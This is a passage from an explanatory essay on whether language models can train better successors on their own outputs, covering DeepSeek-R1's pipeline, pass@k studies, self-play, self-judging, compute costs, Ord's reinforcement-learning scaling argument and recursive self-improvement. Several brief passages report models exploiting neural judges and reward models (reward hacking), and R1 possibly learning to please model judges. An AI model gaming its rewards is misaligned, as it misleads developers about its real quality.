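Progress stopped once the model no longer solved any new training problems, because a problem it never solves adds nothing to the data. Zelikman and colleagues got around this by giving the model the right answer as a hint for each problem it had failed, having it write reasoning that led to that answer, and deleting the hint from the training example. This brings harder problems into the data but weakens the check, since a model given the answer can reach it through bad reasoning.

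The check was lenient. Each everyday-knowledge question had five options, so a random guess would pass a fifth of the time, even if the reasoning before it was wrong.

### One turn of the loop at DeepSeek

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the process at a much larger scale. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained sparse model with 671 billion parameters, and trained it by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples. In each of 10,400 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Simple rules compared its final answers in mathematics with reference answers, and test cases checked its programs. DeepSeek did not use neural networks to judge the answers to these tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges.

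The resulting model, R1-Zero, raised its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its written reasoning also grew much longer during training, although nobody had told it to write more.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek used the model to produce training data for a better one. The team had R1-Zero answer each of a few thousand questions several times and kept the readable responses with correct answers. People and an existing DeepSeek model then rewrote these in a more natural style. The team fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the rewritten examples, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

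DeepSeek then used that model to produce the next dataset. It sampled several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, fine-tuned on the whole set, and ran another stage of reinforcement learning to produce the final model, DeepSeek-R1.

A base model had therefore produced a reasoning model, whose traces helped to train another model. The table compares the two reasoning models.

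| Benchmark | R1-Zero | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, Chinese school mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating, competitive programming | 1,444 | 2,029 |

R1 was much better than R1-Zero at programming, but its mathematics results were mixed and its science score fell. DeepSeek mainly wanted a more readable and versatile model, so these results don't mean R1 failed, but they are weak evidence that gains build up from one turn to the next. R1 had the same base model as R1-Zero and also received extra data and more reinforcement learning, so its programming gains may not have come from the traces.

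The set of about 800,000 examples contains roughly 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek had pretrained the base model. The tenfold increase in compute in the earlier worked example needed 10,000 times as many extra tokens as this set contains. DeepSeek used its traces in post-training, where this amount is enough to matter. The experiment did not test whether such traces could help pretrain a bigger model.

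DeepSeek found that some web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from other models' reasoning before its own reinforcement learning began.

An earlier model also helped build one of the verifiers. DeepSeek had collected 7,655 competitive programming problems whose test cases were not public, so it had DeepSeek-V2.5 write programs to generate new ones. The team threw out tests that known correct solutions failed and selected tests that caught known wrong solutions. A model can extend a verifier this way as long as reliable solutions already exist.

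A year later, the company passed on reasoning skill differently. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, it trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, programming and following instructions, each by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model from all of them by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities its teachers give to each token. This method also passes skills gained from checked attempts to another model, but it does not rely on a stored collection of traces that a developer could add to a pretraining set.

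### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers usually test whether reinforcement learning adds ability by giving a model many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 shows roughly which problems the model can solve at all.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

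Both results can hold at once. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A 90% of the time and B never, so its average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

With enough attempts, a model can also guess a correct answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on some of the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 school mathematics problems that the base model had solved with under 5% accuracy, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. On AIME, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. The team concluded that the base model sets the limit of what current reinforcement learning can achieve.

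Even if this is right, the loop could still improve models a lot. Across six reinforcement learning methods, the trained models' accuracy on a single attempt was more than 40 points below what the base model could reach in 256 attempts. Closing that gap would make a model far more useful, but the gains would end there unless something else expanded the range of problems it could solve.

Training on another model's traces did widen the range of problems a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. But R1 is far larger than its student, so this does not show that a model can widen its own range, or that of a larger successor.

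Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in pass@256 does not rule out new ability. In their runs, the model made eight attempts at each problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the model would almost certainly solve the problem in 256 attempts, so further training on it cannot expand the set of problems the model can solve. It can only make the model rely more on the approaches it already uses most, which may make it lose solutions to other problems.

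Researchers tracked the problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model became able to solve some of them, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number that it could solve before. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

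They then developed a method that gives most weight to such problems and skips those the model usually solves. The table shows pass@256 for the base model, ordinary reinforcement learning and the new method.

| Benchmark | Base model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
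| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

On three of the four benchmarks, the new method mostly preserved what the base model could already do. The gain on AIME is larger, but AIME has only 30 problems, so a ten-point gain means solving three more of them.

Failing 256 times also does not prove that a model cannot solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would fail all 256 about 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues allow for sampling noise in a separate analysis, but no finite number of attempts can distinguish a new ability from one that was previously very rare.

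That distinction may not matter for the loop. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that long problems are hard because the chances of getting each step right multiply together. If a solution takes 50 steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete it about once in 70,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises that rate to 95%, the model will succeed about once in 13 attempts. The developer can then collect solutions that were almost impossible to find before, even though the model has learned no new kind of step.

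Other work from 2026 gives each side some support. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 patterns of internal activity linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in reinforcement learning and clear by the end. The paper presents this as evidence that training created them, though they could have been present earlier but too weak to detect. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites experiments in which models learned to combine skills from pretraining, but says it is unclear how far they can learn entirely new ones.

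*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, for example, eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time. Training can then settle on a wrong approach before the model has produced a right one. The paper proposes a method to protect these rare solutions but does not claim that the method finds solutions the base model lacks.

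More training with the usual method does not seem to help. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of passes over the training problems from 5 to 20, average accuracy on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. These experiments used a single set of about 7,500 mathematics problems, so they do not show what a leading developer could achieve with many more problems and a larger model. Yue and colleagues also left open whether reinforcement learning on a larger scale could overtake the base model.

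A narrower model is a problem for the loop mainly if developers use it to find the next round's solutions. They can avoid some of the damage by keeping the base model, as Zelikman and colleagues did, and sampling from both models. They can also stop training early. After 5 passes, a model trained with one of the methods that Chen and colleagues tested had kept most of its gain in accuracy and lost much less of its reach.

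### Problems that a model sets itself

A model eventually has little left to learn from a fixed set of problems. Over Chen and colleagues' 20 passes, the share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%. After the fifth pass, accuracy on the training problems kept rising, from 69% to 77%, but accuracy on new problems stayed at about 72%.

One answer is to have the model write new problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), the same model proposes programming tasks and then tries to solve them. The tasks include predicting a program's output, finding an input that would produce a given output, and working out a program from examples. According to *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), running the code checks that each task is valid and supplies the correct answer. The model earns rewards both for solving tasks and for proposing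 good ones, and nobody has to write the questions or an answer key.

The proposed tasks have to be neither too easy nor too hard. With 16 attempts and a success rate of p, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers, which GRPO needs in order to learn anything, is:

1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16

This is almost 100% when p is 50%, but only 15% when p is 1% or 99%. So the proposer must keep making the tasks harder as the solver improves.

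A model that sets its own programming tasks can produce unlimited problems with reliable answers, which is much of what AlphaZero had, but the problems may not be worth solving. The model could make a task harder by adding lines of arbitrary arithmetic, and its successor might then get better at arithmetic without learning anything useful for designing software. The evidence from Guha and colleagues that model-written mathematics questions work as well as human ones covers only one round of training, so it doesn't show how many rounds a model could continue before its own questions stopped teaching it anything.

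### When the model is also the judge

When there is no answer key or program to check the answers, a model can judge its own attempts. This helps only if it recognises right answers more reliably than it produces them. Suppose it accepts 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If half its attempts are right, filtering raises that share to 57%, but if only 5% are right, the share rises to just 6.6%. If the model accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, filtering would make the data worse.

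*Mind the Gap* (2024) measured this difference, which it calls the generation-verification gap, on school mathematics problems. A positive gap means a model's own judgments improve its set of answers. The table shows the relative gap, in per cent, for seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5. In one column the model judged each answer by responding to a multiple-choice question, and in the other it reasoned in writing before scoring the answer.

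| Parameters | Multiple-choice judgment | Score after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −1.62 | −0.01 |
| 1.8 billion | 2.36 | 0.95 |
| 4 billion | 4.55 | 2.14 |
| 7 billion | 7.46 | 1.84 |
| 14 billion | −6.09 | 1.69 |
| 32 billion | −2.30 | 1.84 |
| 72 billion | 4.61 | 2.47 |

Multiple-choice judgments helped the 7-billion-parameter model most but made the data worse at 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. Scores given after reasoning were more reliable but never helped much. The gap did not grow steadily with size in either column. These models are several generations old and were not reasoning models, so current ones may judge much better.

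The gap also suggests why improvement would slow down when a model checks its own answers. Each round removes the errors the model can detect, so the remaining errors are increasingly answers it wrongly judges to be correct. More filtering then has little effect, even if the model makes many more attempts.

### Beyond mathematics and code

Verifiers work best when a task has a definite result that a program can check quickly. DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning on 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 15,000 logic puzzles and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. It left out mathematical proofs because it could not easily tell whether they were right.

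Multiple-choice science questions give a weaker signal. With four options, a guess passes a quarter of the time. If 5% of attempts contain sound reasoning and the rest are guesses, only 17% of the attempts that pass will be sound.

Essays have no answer key, so a developer has to rely on people or on a model trained to imitate their preferences. For R1, DeepSeek had an earlier model compare pairs of answers four times each, in random order, kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner, and trained a reward model on them. To limit reward hacking, DeepSeek used such rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

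*DeepSeek-V4* describes using the model being trained as the judge for tasks that are hard to check. The model writes an assessment based on a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek reports robust scoring with few human labels. But a model that judges its own answers may miss the same mistakes it makes when writing them. Li and colleagues' judge came to reject nearly everything after learning from its own verdicts, which shows that this kind of training also needs outside checks.

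Long projects are also difficult to check. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because evaluating each attempt took too long, and R1 did not improve greatly on DeepSeek's earlier model in that area. A project lasting weeks might produce only one result for thousands of decisions, and tests may miss some important qualities, such as how easy the code will be to change later.

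The loop could still improve these areas if skill in mathematics and programming transferred to them. DeepSeek's intermediate results partly test this, because one stage of R1's training concentrated on reasoning tasks. The table shows scores before that stage, after it, and for the finished model.

| Benchmark | Before | After reasoning stage | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
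| LiveCodeBench, programming | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions in many subjects | 74.1 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, quality of general answers | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard, quality of general answers | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |

Reasoning training greatly improved scores on exam questions, which have definite answers and partly resemble the science questions used in training. On the two benchmarks of general answers, one score rose by about six points and the other fell by about four. Most of the later improvement on those two benchmarks came after DeepSeek added general examples and rewards based on preferences.

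Even that improvement may overstate how much better the answers became. Models judge both benchmarks, and DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's judging format to create the preference data for its reward model. R1 may therefore have learned partly to write answers that such judges score highly, which people would not necessarily prefer.

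## What the loop costs, and whether leading models show it working

A verifier throws out most of a model's attempts at a hard problem, but generating all of them still takes compute. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes about 6N. If the developer kept every attempt, generating them would take about a third as much compute as training a model of the same size on them once. If the developer keeps one attempt in 64, generation takes about 128N FLOP for each token kept, about 21 times as much as training on it.

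More generally, when a generator with M parameters writes traces for a model with N parameters and the developer keeps a share s of them:

generation compute / training compute = M / (3 × s × N)

If the two models are the same size and one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the ratio is 333. If a round of training then raises the success rate to one in twenty, the ratio for the same problems falls to about 7. But the developer will then want to move on to harder problems, where the ratio is high again.

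### Paying for text with compute

In the earlier worked example, a developer went from a 1-trillion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens to a 3.2-trillion-parameter model that needed 63 trillion. Suppose human text ran out at 20 trillion tokens and the smaller model wrote the other 43 trillion as traces, with one in 64 kept. Generating them would take:

2 × 10^12 × 64 × (4.3 × 10^13) ≈ 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP

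Training the larger model takes 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, and producing the data would take 4.6 times as much compute as that. The total would be about 5.6 times the compute needed if there were enough human text. At the recent fivefold annual growth in training compute, this would delay the model by just over a year. The ratio is almost the same for the next tenfold step, so the delay would not lengthen.

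In this example, developers can make up for a shortage of text by buying chips and electricity. But the calculation assumes that a token of reasoning trace is as useful in pretraining as a token of fresh human text, and nobody has shown that for large models. It also assumes an endless supply of varied problems. However, developers can spread the cost by training on each trace several times or using the same traces for several models.

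Rewriting is far cheaper, because small models do it well and the developer keeps most of the output. Tramel calculates that a 12-billion-parameter model needs about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP to write 1.9 trillion tokens, about 15% of the compute for training an 8-billion-parameter model on 6.3 trillion tokens. He leaves out the compute for reading the source documents, which Roberts and colleagues count. He estimates that a 3-billion-parameter rewriter on NVIDIA's H100 chips costs $14 to $35 per billion tokens. At that price, 43 trillion tokens of rewrites would cost $0.6 million to $1.5 million.

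Price is therefore unlikely to limit rewriting. Tramel warns that more text in the same format soon stops helping, however little it costs. He cites the developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, who found that training once on each of ten different rewrites worked at least as well as training ten times on one. The expensive part of the loop needs a strong model and many failed attempts.

### Ord's case against reinforcement learning

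Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute, since the model has to generate every attempt it learns from. Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) that this kind of training improves models too slowly to replace growth in pretraining.

Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, started from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. Both show scores on the AIME mathematics competition rising in a roughly straight line as compute grows on a logarithmic scale. When o1 used 100 times as much compute to answer, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, the score rose from about 33% to 66%. The second line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times as much compute.

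Other results from OpenAI fit this estimate. A later graph shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold across o1 and o3. On another test, o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and matched it with about a third as many tokens.

To compare this with pretraining, Ord used two earlier estimates that a 1,000-fold increase in the compute used in answering helps about as much as a 100-fold increase in training compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as answering does for the same gain, so it would take a millionfold increase to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute.

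The early gains took little extra compute because developers had started with so little reinforcement learning. Raising reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases total training compute by only about a tenth. Once it equals pretraining compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A further millionfold increase in compute would require a million data centres as large as the one that held the 200,000 chips used for Grok 4.

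Ord concluded that most further gains would have to come from letting models write out more reasoning before they answer. Developers would pay for the extra computation every time someone used the model. Branwen's version of the loop is meant to avoid this, because the developer pays for a long search once and then trains later models on the result.

### How strong the case is

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, but each token was more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months.

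Part of the fall in cost comes from training smaller models on the reasoning traces of larger ones. This is good evidence that traces can make an existing ability cheaper, but much weaker evidence that they can help a successor outperform the model that produced them, which the loop requires. Epoch AI adds that models trained this way seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the trend may overstate how quickly useful ability gets cheaper.

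The estimate of 10,000 is also uncertain, because it comes from slopes on a few graphs and better training methods can change the slope. In one set of smaller experiments that Epoch AI cites, an improved method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each tenfold increase in compute. If leading developers have since doubled the slope in OpenAI's graphs, the factor of 10,000 falls to 100 and the factor of a million falls to 1,000.

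One of Ord's explanations for the poor returns, in *How well does RL scale?* (2025), an online version of his article, was that reinforcement learning extracts little information from each unit of compute. A reader replied that a constant disadvantage would lower the line of performance against compute without making it less steep. Longer answers could make it less steep, because each attempt then takes more compute. Ord calculated that if answers lengthen steadily during training, as they did for DeepSeek's R1, 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many training steps.

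Ord estimates that reinforcement learning compute must grow 1,000-fold to match the gain from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The reader guessed that about 30- to 100-fold would be enough. The difference matters a great deal if a shortage of text stops pretraining from growing. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would then be worth only about a 2.2-fold increase in pretraining compute by Ord's estimate, but a 3.2- to 4.6-fold increase by the reader's.

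Another reader argued that Ord had missed the main purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let a model do things it could not do with any amount of extra working. Epoch AI agrees that this happens but thinks much of the gain comes from helping models use longer answers well. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that longer tasks naturally take more computation. If a model completes longer tasks at the same fraction of what a person would cost, its improvement has not made AI labour less competitive.

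### A measurement of how the two kinds of training combine

Few researchers outside the large AI labs can afford to vary both pretraining and reinforcement learning in a language model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess instead. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on games between people. They then used a pretrained model to generate possible continuations of chess puzzles, and fine-tuned models to write out such continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models on puzzles by reinforcement learning, rewarding them only if every move was right.

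The share of puzzles solved on the first attempt, R, followed this law:

R = f(pretraining loss) + g × (log C − log C0)

C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C0 is a fixed reference amount. Each tenfold increase in C therefore adds the same number of points, g, the pattern Ord saw in OpenAI's graphs. But g was larger for models pretrained on more tokens and, to a lesser extent, for bigger models. Lower pretraining loss also predicted a better result at any given amount of reinforcement learning.

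A shortage of text could therefore mean that the developer starts reinforcement learning from a weaker model and also gains less from each increase in compute. Shen and colleagues varied only human games in pretraining, so they did not test whether synthetic text would raise g as much.

They also estimated that the best share of the budget for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Ord's figures suggest a similar share. If the gains from the two kinds of training are logarithmic and add together, each should get compute in proportion to its gain from a tenfold increase. Ord's ratio of three to one then gives reinforcement learning 25%. Poor returns are therefore a reason to limit its share of the budget, but not to stop scaling it up. The agreement may be a coincidence, since one estimate comes from small chess models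 and the other from OpenAI's graphs.

The team repeated part of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. They compared checkpoints pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens, and those with more pretraining again did better after reinforcement learning and improved faster during it. Even 200 billion tokens is hundreds of times less text than leading developers use.

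The best division of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning changes when text runs out. One reader of Ord's article expected text to run out at training runs of 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, while reinforcement learning could keep using more compute. The reader thought reinforcement learning might take 70% of a large compute budget in practice, because developers can use it to teach skills that natural text does not.

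### From Orion to GPT-5 and Gemini 3

The most direct report of synthetic data disappointing in a leading model concerns Orion, which OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5. In late 2024, the news site The Information reported that Altman had told staff in May that he expected Orion to be significantly better than OpenAI's previous flagship. Some employees who had used it said the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and one said it might not beat earlier models at programming. According to employees and other researchers, developers were running out of good text, and the synthetic data they added was making the new model resemble older ones.

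Sceptics of the loop would predict this, but the evidence is weak because the accounts are anonymous and include no comparison with a model trained without the synthetic data. Orion also had a smaller increase in compute than its predecessors. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord puts the increase for GPT-4.5 at about tenfold. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a tenfold increase with plenty of text lowers the avoidable loss by about a third, whereas the earlier hundredfold increases would have lowered it by more than half. Orion could therefore have disappointed people even if its training data had been excellent.

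Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. OpenAI has publicly acknowledged using o3 to generate some of GPT-5's training data. This supports the claim that a model's output can improve its successor, but it is weak evidence that such output can supply the training data for a bigger model, because OpenAI seems to have made a better model with a smaller training run.

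Google's experience suggests the opposite. Vinyals, who said of Gemini 3 that there were no walls in sight, rejected the belief that scaling was over and said the gap between Gemini 2.5 and 3 was "as big as we've ever seen". As a leader of the project, he was well placed to know, but he also had an interest in praising it. The jump could have come from more human text, more synthetic text, images and video, a larger model or better methods.

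### What developers have disclosed

Developers of open models publish more, and the amount of synthetic text they report using in pretraining has grown quickly. All the figures in this table except Solar Open's come from Tramel's lecture.

| Model or dataset | Year | Synthetic tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 2023 | about 7 billion | not given |
| Phi-4 | 2024 | about 400 billion | about 40% |
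| Nemotron-CC | 2024 | 1.9 trillion | 30% |
| Solar Open | 2026 | 4.5 trillion | 23% |

Microsoft's early Phi models relied heavily on textbooks and exercises written by other models. Tramel thinks this approach does not scale to trillions of tokens, because nobody can list everything a model should know. He notes that Microsoft later mixed in more web text. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC instead had models rewrite web text, which supplied the facts and variety. The growth in synthetic text is therefore mostly evidence that developers can get more out of human text. That growth does not depend on each generation of models writing better data than the last.

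Some evidence suggests that reasoning data also helps in pretraining. Tramel describes an experiment in which Syeda Nahida Akter and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, a fifth of them reasoning data in mathematics, science and programming. The table compares this model's programming scores with those of a model trained without that data.

| Stage | Without reasoning data | With reasoning data |
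|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 40.9% | 49.9% |
| After fine-tuning | 7.1% | 16.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 13.2% | 32.4% |

The tests differed between stages, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The advantage lasted through later training, which suggests that post-training alone could not make up for reasoning data left out earlier. This is one of the more encouraging results for the loop because it concerns reasoning data in pretraining rather than rewritten web pages. But the experiment trained a fairly small model on about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data, and much of the gain may come from better coverage of mathematics and code.

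NVIDIA has used a similar method for Nemotron 3 Nano. One model reads a scientific passage and writes a difficult question inspired by it. A model then answers the question without seeing the passage, so it has to reason from what it has already learned. NVIDIA produced 9 million examples and found that scores on mathematics, programming and general knowledge improved when the examples made up 4% to 8% of the training mixture.

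At least one developer, DeepSeek, has kept making its models bigger. It reports that the total parameters of its largest model and the text used to pretrain it both more than doubled between V3 and V4-Pro. DeepSeek therefore found enough text for a much bigger model, but the totals do not show how much of the added text was written by people.

### Whether progress has sped up

If the loop were both strong and responsible for most progress, improvement might be accelerating. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the best models improved by about 15 points a year from 2024 to September 2026. Progress did not obviously slow as the forecast shortage of text approached. But a steady rise is not clear evidence of acceleration either, especially since developers were using much more compute each year.

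In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. This finding covers everything AI contributes to the company's research, including code, experiments and data. It rules out a loop that was already greatly speeding up progress, though there could still be a useful one that adds a modest amount each year.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong these feedback effects would have to be for progress to accelerate without any growth in compute or staff. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little training compute a model needs to reach a given ability. In their basic model, progress accelerates if:

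x + y × z > 1

Here x is the percentage by which a 1% rise in efficiency increases the rate at which researchers find further improvements. It is usually well below 1, because easy ideas run out. A 1% rise in AI ability increases that rate by y%, and a 1% rise in efficiency increases AI ability by z%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point on the Capabilities Index, which they use to measure ability, would have to raise AI research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be growing.

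Even 9% may be too high. Compounded over a year in which the index rises by 15 points, it would make research 3.6 times as productive. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding unless a shortage of computing power for experiments, or of something else, kept most of the extra productivity from speeding up progress. The estimate is based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, which may not reflect the speed of a whole research programme.

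The calculation also does not directly test whether models can train on their predecessors' output, because it mainly concerns AI systems helping to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues treat data as a separate input whose shortage could weaken the feedback, and they cite research on both sides of that question. They also allow that progress might speed up only on tasks that are easy to check, such as optimising code, while more general ability improves at its usual pace. A loop built on verifiers could produce that result.

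### Why outsiders cannot divide the credit

Published estimates of algorithmic progress vary too widely to show reliably how much improvement is left over for synthetic data to explain. Cunningham and colleagues list four estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given ability falls. For pretraining alone, one estimate is a factor of 3 a year, and another is 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. For training as a whole, the other two are factors of 3.5 and 10 a year. Estimates of the training compute used for models released since 2024 are also uncertain.

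Synthetic data can also look like algorithmic progress if the compute used to generate it isn't counted. In one comparison Tramel gives, a model trained on a mixture that included rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter model needed 23.2 billion tokens to match one trained on 180 billion tokens of ordinary web text. The method was 7.8 times as efficient when only the model's own training was counted, and 5.8 times when the compute for the rewrites was included. The difference would be much larger if a developer kept only one in 64 of the traces it generated.

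Outsiders cannot make that correction for leading models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. They found no public data on how much leading developers spend on running models for research, so outsiders cannot tell how much compute already goes into writing data for the next model. They ask developers to publish that spending, along with training compute for models released since 2024. To judge whether synthetic text is supporting bigger models, outsiders would also need to know how much of each pretraining set is synthetic, and how well a model of the same size performs without that text.
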